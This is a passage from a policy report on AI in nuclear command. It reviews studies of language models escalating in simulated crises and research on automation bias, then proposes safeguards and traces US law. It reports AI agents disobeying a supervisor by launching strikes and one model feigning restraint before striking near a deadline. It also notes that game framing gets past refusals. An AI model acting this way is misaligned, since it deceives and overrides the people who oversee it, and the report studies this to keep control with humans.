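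A country's escalation score for a day is the sum of the points for its actions: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. A country that opened peace talks and made one show of force would score 2 for the day.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's escalation score rose the most, from about 10 points to 26 in the calm scenario. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in the jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the calm scenario, about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, an average of 1.2 in each game of nearly 600 actions.

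The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and it justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Developers don't normally offer such models to the public, but the result still matters because, as Rivera and colleagues point out, further training can fairly easily remove a finished model's restraint.

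All these models are now obsolete. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the calm scenario with a different one, Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, to test whether a user with no technical background could make it less aggressive. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Leaving the temperature at 1 but telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score to 2.76. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

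Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results support a narrower claim. Nuclear actions fell to zero under the de-escalation instruction, but from only about six across ten games. The game also didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve a model's escalation score, a similarly short addition by a hurried officer or an intruder might raise it just as much.

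### Comparing models with human experts

Neither study had human players, so neither could show whether people would have escalated less. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national-security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise an American president during a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The teams had no nuclear options. They first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon against Chinese militia boats, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of experts facing the same choices, in 80 games for each set-up.

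Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts'. GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the more capable models did not behave more like the human experts. These counts weight every action equally, but some of the differences were serious. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use the new weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis. The first priority was to protect American service members, and the model may have put that above everything else.

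The simulated advisers also made short statements and mostly agreed with one another, a "farcical harmony" that persisted when the researchers told them to debate. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. Newer models may do better, but a staff that used a model like these to rehearse a meeting of advisers would hear the same opinion repeated and learn little about how a particular foreign leader might react.

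### The King's College London games

Newspapers began covering this research after Payne (2026) reported in *AI Arms and Influence* that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of his simulated crises. Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each pair of models played six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

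Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that went higher gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Any nuclear move, even a warning, carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushed the move one to three steps up the ladder.

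In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the step for limited nuclear use or a higher one. Two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities, so the number of games with an actual nuclear strike may be slightly lower. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

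Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior sharply. In its six games without a deadline, it reached the step for nuclear use once and lost every game against another model. In its eight games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that step every time and won six. In one of those games, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then, near the end, ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". That order was one of the two moves that an accident turned into all-out war.

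A model that looks cautious in an open-ended test may therefore behave very differently under time pressure. But the games with deadlines also used more alarming scenarios. In one, the models read that an attack was imminent and that success "requires decisive nuclear action"; in another, defeat would mean the leaders' imprisonment or execution. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

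The scoring rules also favoured escalation. A player that made a concession lost territory, and threats against cities gained little unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon. Still, the rules did not force any player to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis about alliances, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. There were no human players, so the study cannot show whether people would have behaved differently under the same rules.

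Press coverage made the headline figure sound worse than it was. Even AI Frontiers, which criticises the attention paid to such studies, wrote that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The 95% is a share of the games, not of the roughly 650 choices the models made, and a single nuclear choice was enough for a game to be counted.

### The same models in other tests

No later study has repeated Payne's games exactly, but two have tested GPT-5.2 and other recent models with different setups. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models one move in a board game. Only the models' side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Each model played 30 times in each of three scenarios and four languages.

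Five of the models launched in most or all runs, whatever the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often. When its side was already winning easily, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to use Japanese. He suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may explain the difference, but he could not inspect the training data to check.

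For a military user, the rise from 40% to 93% is probably the more worrying result, because an instruction to do all the analysis in English looks harmless and few officers would think to test it. The absence of launches in Japanese doesn't rule them out, since a model that launched 9% of the time would have about a 6% chance of showing none in 30 runs.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest test. Eight American and Chinese models recommended a course of action in 151 scenarios written by international-relations scholars, about half of them on whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. They asked every question five times, shuffling the answer choices each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

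Here the models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, and the highest rate for any model was 1.9% of answers on escalation. They recommended threatening nuclear use much more often. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged across all eight models, it was 31% for advice to North Korea and 10% for advice to the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited them. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the others.

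The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Caution on one subject did not carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

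GPT-5.2 appears in all three 2026 studies, with very different results.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Win a contest of up to 40 turns | Reached the step for nuclear use in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with deadline | Win before time ran out | Reached that step in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | Make one move in a game where launching always wins | Launched in 90 of 90 runs |
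| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options, with no winner or score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The rows use different units, so they can't be compared exactly, but differences in counting cannot explain a gap this wide. The model used nuclear weapons readily when the rules rewarded their use and hardly ever when it was giving advice with nothing to win. A claim that a model "uses nuclear weapons 95% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules of the game.

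### What the games can and cannot show

Researchers can use simulated crises to compare models under identical conditions and find which details change their answers. The answers seem to depend on deadlines, instructions and the country receiving the advice, and they also vary by chance. These tests are useful to buyers, who would otherwise see only a few impressive demonstrations.

The games provide much less evidence about how a state would use a model. An armed force would probably add its own instructions, classified documents and other software, and the resulting system could behave better or worse than the public version. Jensen and colleagues also gave the models a fixed list of answers. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of responses on escalation, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

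Models may also act more recklessly in a game than they would when advising a real president. Touchent presented his scenario as an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. But military staff regularly play war games, so they could get past a model's refusal in the same way without meaning to.

Critics such as AI Frontiers object that these studies test a machine making a decision no leader would give it. Payne also says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The usual reply is that the same tendencies could affect the advice models give people. Elbaum and Panter give the example of an officer at the US European Command who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the model tends to suggest nuclear threats, one may appear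 on the list that reaches the commander. On a question where the model's answers vary from run to run, the list might include a nuclear threat one time but not the next, even if the facts are the same. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which readily suggest such threats could make them seem normal.

That reply is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it, because no human leader made a decision after reading the models' advice. The games are more directly relevant to AI that can act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which AI agents disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning ability did not solve the problem. An agent that did this would be dangerous even if no officer trusted its advice.

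### How people respond to AI advice

Whether bad advice changes a decision depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. It can lead people to do the wrong thing because a machine recommended it, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when the evidence favours relying on it.

Both mistakes have contributed to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot missiles killed three people in two accidents. The missiles' automated identification and tracking systems failed, and the crews routinely left the systems on their automatic settings. The *Vincennes* crew's error is closer to aversion, because they went against correct data from their ship's computer.

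*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines automation bias and algorithm aversion through a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People show automation bias when they abandon a correct answer because the algorithm gives a wrong one, and may be showing aversion when they stick to a wrong answer despite good advice from a reliable algorithm.

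People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their own competence. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be.

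This suggests that a short introductory course could make some officers worse at using AI, by giving them confidence before they understand how it fails. But the survey cannot prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of knowledge. Those who had learned a lot about AI may have been more careful to begin with.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 future officers, all cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what was warranted, even though pressure to act fast might be expected to make some military users over-trust AI.

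Expertise may have helped, since cadets study military technology and receive some training in AI, but there are other possible explanations. The cadets were nearly all preparing for careers in one country's army, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets also took the survey in May 2025, roughly two or more years after the public did, and many people became familiar with chatbots in between. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed it, and those who did may have been unusually interested or conscientious. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot definitively prove that training caused the difference.

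Answering a 12-minute survey is very different from working in a command centre. Cadets are not experienced warning officers, and a wrong answer about an aircraft on a questionnaire has no consequences. Previous research has found that time pressure makes automation bias more likely, and a nuclear warning would put people under far more time pressure than any survey. Self-doubt may also matter. Horowitz and Kahn cite experiments in which people blamed themselves for an AI's mistakes and kept relying on it.

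More accurate software does not remove automation bias. According to research that Kahn and colleagues review, people make more errors of this kind with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

### What to measure before allowing AI advice

A military should test the complete system its staff would use, including the same instructions, documents and software. Testers should ask each question many times, varying the wording, the deadline, the order of the options and the language of the analysis. They should record how often the advice switches between nuclear and non-nuclear options when the relevant facts stay the same. Jensen and colleagues do not say how much inconsistency is acceptable. Officials should set that limit before they see the results, or they will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieves.

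Experienced officers and civilian advisers should answer the same questions as the model, without using AI. Suppose the model threatens nuclear force in 20% of cases. If the experts do so equally often, the model is no more aggressive than the people it advises, but if they do so in only 2% of cases, its advice would push them towards escalation. Because experts disagree, testers would need answers from many of them, including people who doubt the value of nuclear threats.

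The next step, as with warning software, is a trial in which some officers work without the AI and others receive correct advice, wrong advice, or no alert when there should have been one. Besides counting mistakes, testers should record whether officers looked at any other evidence before deciding, since an officer who agrees with the AI without checking is right only when the AI is. Officers should work in teams under realistic time limits, as they would in a crisis conference.

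Such trials need more people than most studies have had. Suppose 10% of officers recommend a nuclear threat without AI, and testers want to detect a rise to 15% with it. If each officer judges one scenario, the testers would need nearly 700 officers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Giving each officer several scenarios would reduce the number needed, but a trial with 50 officers could easily miss an effect that would matter in a real crisis.

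The most important figure is how often the AI makes a mistake that people fail to catch. In a hypothetical example, an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and officers catch 90% of its mistakes, so one case in 1,000 goes wrong. An improved version makes a fifth as many mistakes, in 0.2% of cases, but officers trust it more and catch only 40% of them. As a result, 1.2 cases in 1,000 go wrong, slightly more than before.

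A short trial full of deliberate errors would miss this effect, because officers would soon learn to be suspicious. Testers also need long exercises in which the AI performs well for weeks and then fails once, without warning. They should repeat these exercises after major software updates and compare the results with those of officers who had extra staff or time instead of AI.

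## Building safeguards that keep the nuclear decision with people

Trials can reveal that officers miss an AI's mistakes, but designers then have to change the system so that people can catch them. A president who personally gives a launch order can still have little control over the decision if software chose the facts in the briefing, the missiles seemed too close to leave time for questions, or the software had already processed every source that could have contradicted it.

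The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) notes that "human in the loop" once covered the people who checked and analysed warning-system data and dealt with technical faults, as well as the final order. AI could take over all of that checking without formally changing the president's authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative finds it unclear what human control would then mean, especially if AI had sped up events so much that leaders needed AI to keep up.

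### Four conditions for effective control

Besides information, time and the authority to refuse, effective human control takes some understanding of the machine. An inspector can test for all four.

| Condition | What the person needs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | At least one source about the attack that no AI has processed | Switch off the AI during an exercise and see whether officers can still assess the warning |
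| Time | Enough minutes to read the evidence, ask a question and hear the answer | Time these steps in unannounced drills, and report the slowest runs as well as the average |
| Understanding | Knowledge of what the software measures and how it fails | Describe several faults to officers and ask which ones the software would miss |
| Authority to refuse | Freedom to reject the output without penalty | Compare the paperwork and later promotions of officers who accepted and rejected advice |

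Different people have to meet these conditions at different points. A president won't know how a missile-plume classifier fails, so someone in the conference has to know and be able to interrupt. A warning officer who reports "no confidence" while the screen shows 40 missiles must be sure the report will reach the conference unchanged.

The conditions also conflict, because each extra source takes time to read. A leader may know a lot about the attack but little about the possible responses. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries that algorithms will give commanders lists of responses that leave out more creative solutions. Planners could check for this by writing their own list before they see the software's.

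### Firebreaks and independent warning

A firebreak is a technical or procedural barrier that stops an AI output from leading automatically to nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association proposes a simple firebreak that separates the early-warning system from the system that authorises nuclear use and requires a person to carry information between them. An officer might read the warning on one terminal and enter it on another that has no connection to the first. The second terminal could accept only a short form giving the number of objects, their origin, the confidence level and the sources. A fault or an intruder in the warning network could then affect the command network only by misleading the officer.

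An officer who retypes whatever the screen shows will still pass on an error, only half a minute later, so the officer needs a reason to stop and check. A written rule would help, for example that nobody may enter "high confidence" unless two sources agree and at least one of them involves no AI.

The rule requires a separate warning channel. Engineers could copy the satellite's signal before any AI processes it and send the copy to older, rule-based software on its own network. A second team would read that software's output and record its judgement before seeing the AI's. The older software does not have to be more accurate than the AI, as long as it fails for different reasons. The Arms Control Association describes an AI that has trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks and learned warning signs that mean nothing in practice. It might mistake a conventional strike, or a single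 nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack. A program that only counts launches and tracks missile speed would report a few missiles and leave the interpretation to people.

Modernisation puts such channels at risk because they look redundant. The Arms Control Association wants the new American command system to reproduce the old one's layers of human oversight and leave out extraneous software functions. Read strictly, this recommendation could exclude the tools Agahi describes for spotting faulty sensors, though engineers could run them on a copy of the data.

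Labels on AI-derived information, such as the disclosure that Shanahan wants for generative AI, show leaders which information depends on a model. In a warning conference, though, the label has to fit into a briefing that may last 30 seconds. An "AI-assisted" label would soon appear on almost everything, and people would stop noticing it. A more useful label would give the number of sources and whether they are independent of the AI, such as "two sources report an attack, neither independent of the AI". Staff would have to record the origin of each item as it arrived, because nobody could trace it during the conference.

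### Second people and coded locks

Under two-person rules, nobody may work on a nuclear weapon or its launch equipment without a second qualified person present who would notice a wrong step. In American missile control centres, two officers must turn their switches at the same time, and the two sets of switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

Coded locks, known in the United States as permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that higher command holds. Some versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Berghofer (2025) reports in *Guarding the unthinkable* that the US Navy added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. Until then, a submarine's crew did not need a code from outside the boat.

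Both safeguards need some changes to account for AI. Software must never count as one of the two people, and two officers who read the same AI display are relying on a single source. The codes should stay on devices that no AI can reach, so that an AI agent that broke into the command network could not unlock anything. In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets Americans with nuclear duties, will have to expand as AI enters nuclear command. One reason he gives is that some people's behaviour has changed after they spent time with AI systems.

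These older safeguards do little about the failure that AI makes most likely. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) sorts nuclear safeguards into those that make sure forces obey only genuine orders, those that limit the damage one compromised unit can do, and those that check whether the order itself is sound. Leaders readily adopt the first two kinds because they protect the leader's own control. They often resist checks on their orders, such as a requirement that a second party agree. But if an AI gave a president a false picture of an attack, the resulting order would be genuine, every code would be valid, and both officers would have good reason to turn their keys.

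A modest check would bar the command centre from transmitting a launch order until a second official confirms that at least one source without AI supports the warning of an attack. The official would have no say over whether to retaliate, which might make the rule easier for a president to accept. The rule would still limit an authority that American presidents now exercise alone.

### One false warning, minute by minute

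Suppose sunlight reflects off high clouds near Russian missile fields, and an AI model classifies the flashes as 40 missiles. The table traces this warning through two versions of the American system. The version on the left closely follows the timeline Bruce Blair reconstructed for a 30-minute missile flight. The extra minutes in the version on the right are assumptions.

| Step | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
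|---|---|---|
| Detection | **Minutes 0–1.** The AI reports 40 missiles | **Minutes 0–1.** The AI reports 40 missiles; a separate team receives the raw readings |
| Assessment | **Minutes 1–4.** Officers see one merged picture and report high confidence | **Minutes 1–4.** The separate team notices that the flashes do not climb or accelerate as rockets do |
| Handover | **No time.** Software passes the warning on | **Minutes 4–5.** An officer enters "sources disagree" by hand |
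| Conference | **Minutes 4–10.** The president hears about a large attack and a ranked list of responses | **Minutes 5–11.** The president hears that only the AI reports an attack |
| Radar check | **Minutes 10–11.** The same AI, using the false satellite tracks, reads radar clutter as missiles | **Minutes 11–13.** Radar crews, whose data bypasses the AI, report no missiles |
| Decision | **Minutes 11–17.** The president picks the first option | **Minutes 13–17.** The president has four minutes left and no reason to launch |

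In the left-hand version, the first American missiles could leave their silos at about minute 22. At minute 30, no Russian warheads would arrive, but by then nobody could call the American missiles back. A promise to keep a human in the loop would have made no difference, because the president authorised the strike in person after two sensors had apparently given matching warnings.

The version in the right-hand column of the table depends most on the separate team. Without that team, the officer at the handover would have nothing to compare, and the president would learn from the label only that the evidence was weak. The table omits two-person rules and coded locks because they would have worked as intended in both versions.

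### The time that safeguards cost

If the attack were real, both teams would agree and radar would confirm it at minute 13. The president would then have four minutes to decide, instead of six without the safeguards. Entering the warning by hand takes one of the lost minutes, and the radar crews' separate check takes the other. The remaining safeguards add almost no time, because the second team works alongside the AI, staff attach the labels as information arrives, and the launch message already contains the unlocking codes.

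Two minutes out of six is a lot to give up, and anyone who shares Lowther and McGiffin's worry about shrinking warning times would object. But in the fastest attacks, the president would not have time for a considered decision even if every safeguard were removed. In Blair's timeline, about ten minutes pass between the president's decision and the departure of the last silo-based missiles. If warheads could reach the silos within 15 minutes, the president would have to decide by minute 5, one minute after the conference began. For attacks this fast, a country has to either give up on launching before the warheads land or leave the choice to a machine or a prearranged order.

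Kimball favours giving up prompt retaliation. That would mean removing launch under attack from the war plans, training crews and advisers to wait, and relying on forces and command posts that could survive a first strike. The sunlight alarm would then end by itself at minute 30, even if every other safeguard had failed. At the February 2026 meeting behind the Federation of American Scientists report, one panellist argued that responding slowly can also calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk. The report contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, which treats the adoption of AI as a race.

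If the United States waited to respond to a real attack, it might lose most of its silo-based missiles and would then have to retaliate mainly from submarines. The attack could also kill the president before any order went out. A government that feared this might give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, known as pre-delegation, which would put the decision in more hands. If AI became able to find submarines, they would no longer be secure enough to make waiting safe.

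A country's nuclear posture can also push it toward using AI. According to China Brief, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, China is developing early warning for a launch-on-warning posture, which gives it more reason to use AI on the incoming data. A country that plans to launch within minutes of a warning needs fast software, and having that software makes the plan look more workable.

The United States has a stronger case for changing its launch-under-attack posture than for saving two minutes, because its submarines can retaliate even if the president waits. This argument is less persuasive for a state with a few missiles at known sites and no submarines at sea. Changing war plans also takes years. In the meantime, Washington could keep launch under attack in its plans but let officers offer it to the president only after a radar reading that no AI has processed. If a missile's flight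 was too short for that check, officers could not offer the option.

### Signs that control has become nominal

Safeguards can remain in the manual after people have stopped using them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that excessive trust can turn a person who makes the final decision into one who merely watches the AI's, without any change in the rules. Inspectors could look for several signs:

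- Officers approve nearly every recommendation, including wrong ones that testers have planted.
- They respond faster than anyone could read the evidence.
- Their written reasons repeat the software's wording.
- Rejecting advice requires a superior's signature, while accepting it requires nothing.
- The separate warning team is short of staff, or sees the AI's answer before giving its own.
- Exercises stop when the AI breaks down, because nobody can do the work without it.
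- Every exercise with an apparent attack ends in a prompt launch.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether officers are checking the software's advice, because most of a good system's advice should be approved. Testers can check by planting errors. Suppose they give officers 100 recommendations, five of them wrong. Officers who judged every recommendation correctly would approve 95. If the officers approve 99, they have accepted at least four of the five errors.

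Several of these checks need records of what each officer saw, when it appeared and what the officer did next. Kimball calls for independent audits, which would be more credible than a command's reviews of its own staff. Auditors would need security clearances and access to exercises, and few governments will grant those willingly.

### Who would design and test the safeguards

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project to develop specific safeguards. The Arms Control Association leads the project with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European network, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The partners plan to bring together experts on AI and nuclear operations, write a menu of policies, and test them in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. They will begin with the United States, then ask experts on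 other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures would work there. This order is sensible, although a safeguard that suits a country with many submarines may not suit one without them. Tabletop exercises can reveal rules that nobody would follow, but they cannot measure how often tired officers would miss errors.

The risk-assessment proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would have Strategic Command, the defence research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two Pentagon policy offices write one standard method for judging AI in nuclear systems. The method would measure how often a model invents false information, how people use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and how the model and its operators together respond to simulated attacks. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply the method with Strategic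 Command. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior officials that approves requirements for the arsenal, so that the council included people who know about AI.

One weakness of the proposal is that Strategic Command would help judge tools it wants to buy. Another is that the proposal does not say how bad a result must be to rule a tool out. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, would set a numerical limit, such as a chance of accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. They borrow the idea from the regulation of civilian reactors. By 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, and it increasingly let companies choose how to meet such goals.

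Their method starts with an event tree, a diagram that follows an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. In an invented example, an AI produces a false attack warning once in ten years. Other systems fail to correct it one time in 100, officers then miss it one time in 100, and a leader acts on it one time in ten. Multiplying these gives a rate of one accidental launch in a million years, ten times the proposed limit. If the officers have no independent data and miss half of the errors that reach them, the rate rises to one in 20,000 years.

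Nobody knows the true figures, and Saltini and Pan concede that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify. They add that states may find they cannot estimate the risk at all, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high, and they think either would be worth knowing. The tree is more useful for finding weak points than for certifying that a system is safe. In the example, giving officers their own data reduces the risk fiftyfold, which is a reason to pay for the separate channel even if every number is somewhat wrong.

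Fixed rules are easier to verify than risk estimates, so dismissing them as an illusion of safety goes too far. An inspector can confirm that no cable joins two networks, while a risk estimate of one in 10 million depends on a long chain of assumptions. For this reason, reactor regulators kept some fixed requirements, along with layers of backup systems that are unlikely to fail together.

In a fail-safe review, a state examines its whole nuclear system, rather than one tool, for ways its weapons, command systems and procedures could cause accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Berghofer traces the term to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum, which described how bombers could take off on alert but would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction, so they would return home if the radio failed. The same principle would help with AI, where a model crash or a broken link should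 not lead to a launch. Automatic retaliation reverses this, since silence from the leadership can help to trigger an attack.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that people make the important judgements, and that tests can show whether a technology works. AI may undermine all three assumptions. A new review would therefore have to begin by finding out where AI is in use, including in intelligence and conventional forces that supply information to nuclear commanders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that a state can conduct such a review without negotiating with anyone.

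Only the United States is known to have completed comprehensive reviews, according to Berghofer. An independent commission conducted the first between 1990 and 1992, and its recommendations appear to have led to the coded devices on Trident missiles. The second began only in 2022. Reviews 30 years apart are too infrequent for AI models that change every few months, so a state would also need something like the proposed risk assessment each time it adopted or updated a tool.

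Congress ordered both American reviews, and outsiders with access to classified information conducted them. The second ended in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had pressed for the review, reports that Congress has heard the results, though Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not yet. When Berghofer wrote, the Trump administration had not said publicly how it would act on the findings.

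## Writing the limit into United States law, military policy and supplier contracts

American officials and legislators have written limits on AI in nuclear command many times since 2021, but most are advice, policy statements or bills that never passed. Congress put one into law, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, but used the words "should not" and set no penalty. The table starts with the weakest instrument and ends with two proposals that would have the most force.

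| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can waive or undo it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI recommendation, 2021 | Nobody | Not applicable | Later administrations adopted its main idea |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The executive branch, as its own policy | The president | Survives mainly through the 2026 restatement |
| Restatement to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | The executive branch, as its own policy | The president | Current policy |
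| National-security AI framework, October 2024 | Defence and intelligence agencies, as an order | The president | The president rescinded it in June 2026 |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | The executive branch, with no penalty | Congress | In force |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, 2023 | Would have limited federal spending | Congress | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Senate committee's launch ban, June 2026 | Would bind the Pentagon | Congress | Not law as of 8 December |

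### Advice and policy

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI to advise it on AI and defence. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission recommended in January 2021 that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The recommendation covers only giving the order, so software could still produce the warning, write the options and transmit the order.

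The Biden administration went much further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. But the administration did not define "critical", so the Pentagon could decide for itself whether, for example, merging satellite and radar data counts.

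In May 2026 the Trump administration kept the phrase "informing and executing" but dropped "all actions critical to" from the 2022 wording and added "in all cases", which rules out exceptions. If five programs in a row turn sensor readings into a briefing that one officer reads, a critic could use the 2022 wording to insist on a person at each critical step. Under the 2026 wording, the Pentagon could answer that one officer at the end is enough. The administration may not have intended to change the meaning, since it was summarising its policy for other governments and not drafting an order.

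The Biden White House had issued such an order in October 2024. Its framework for AI in national security, which accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds "associated guidance". That phrase covers the framework, so the order has lapsed, although the promise it enforced is still official policy.

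The administration probably did not intend to drop the nuclear rule, because it had repeated the promise only weeks earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a general shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due by early September. Either could restore the rule.

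### Statutes and bills

In the statute reproduced in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" in three respects: how weapons function, how crews validate messages from their commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decisions must take "positive human actions". The reference to validating messages is useful because it covers software that checks whether a launch order is genuine, but the list does not include warning or advice.

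That omission appears deliberate. In the same section, Congress welcomed the "considered use" of AI to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, also reads it as allowing AI in early warning. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, although the Nuclear Posture Review came two years earlier. Congress attached no funding cut-off, reporting duty or waiver to section 1638, though officials hardly need a waiver because the provision is worded only as "should not".

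Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues had proposed a stronger limit in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act. It would have barred federal spending on autonomous weapons that launch nuclear weapons, or select targets for them, without meaningful human control. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, supported the bill partly because it might build confidence with China. Officials cannot easily ignore a spending ban, because federal law forbids them to spend money that Congress has withheld.

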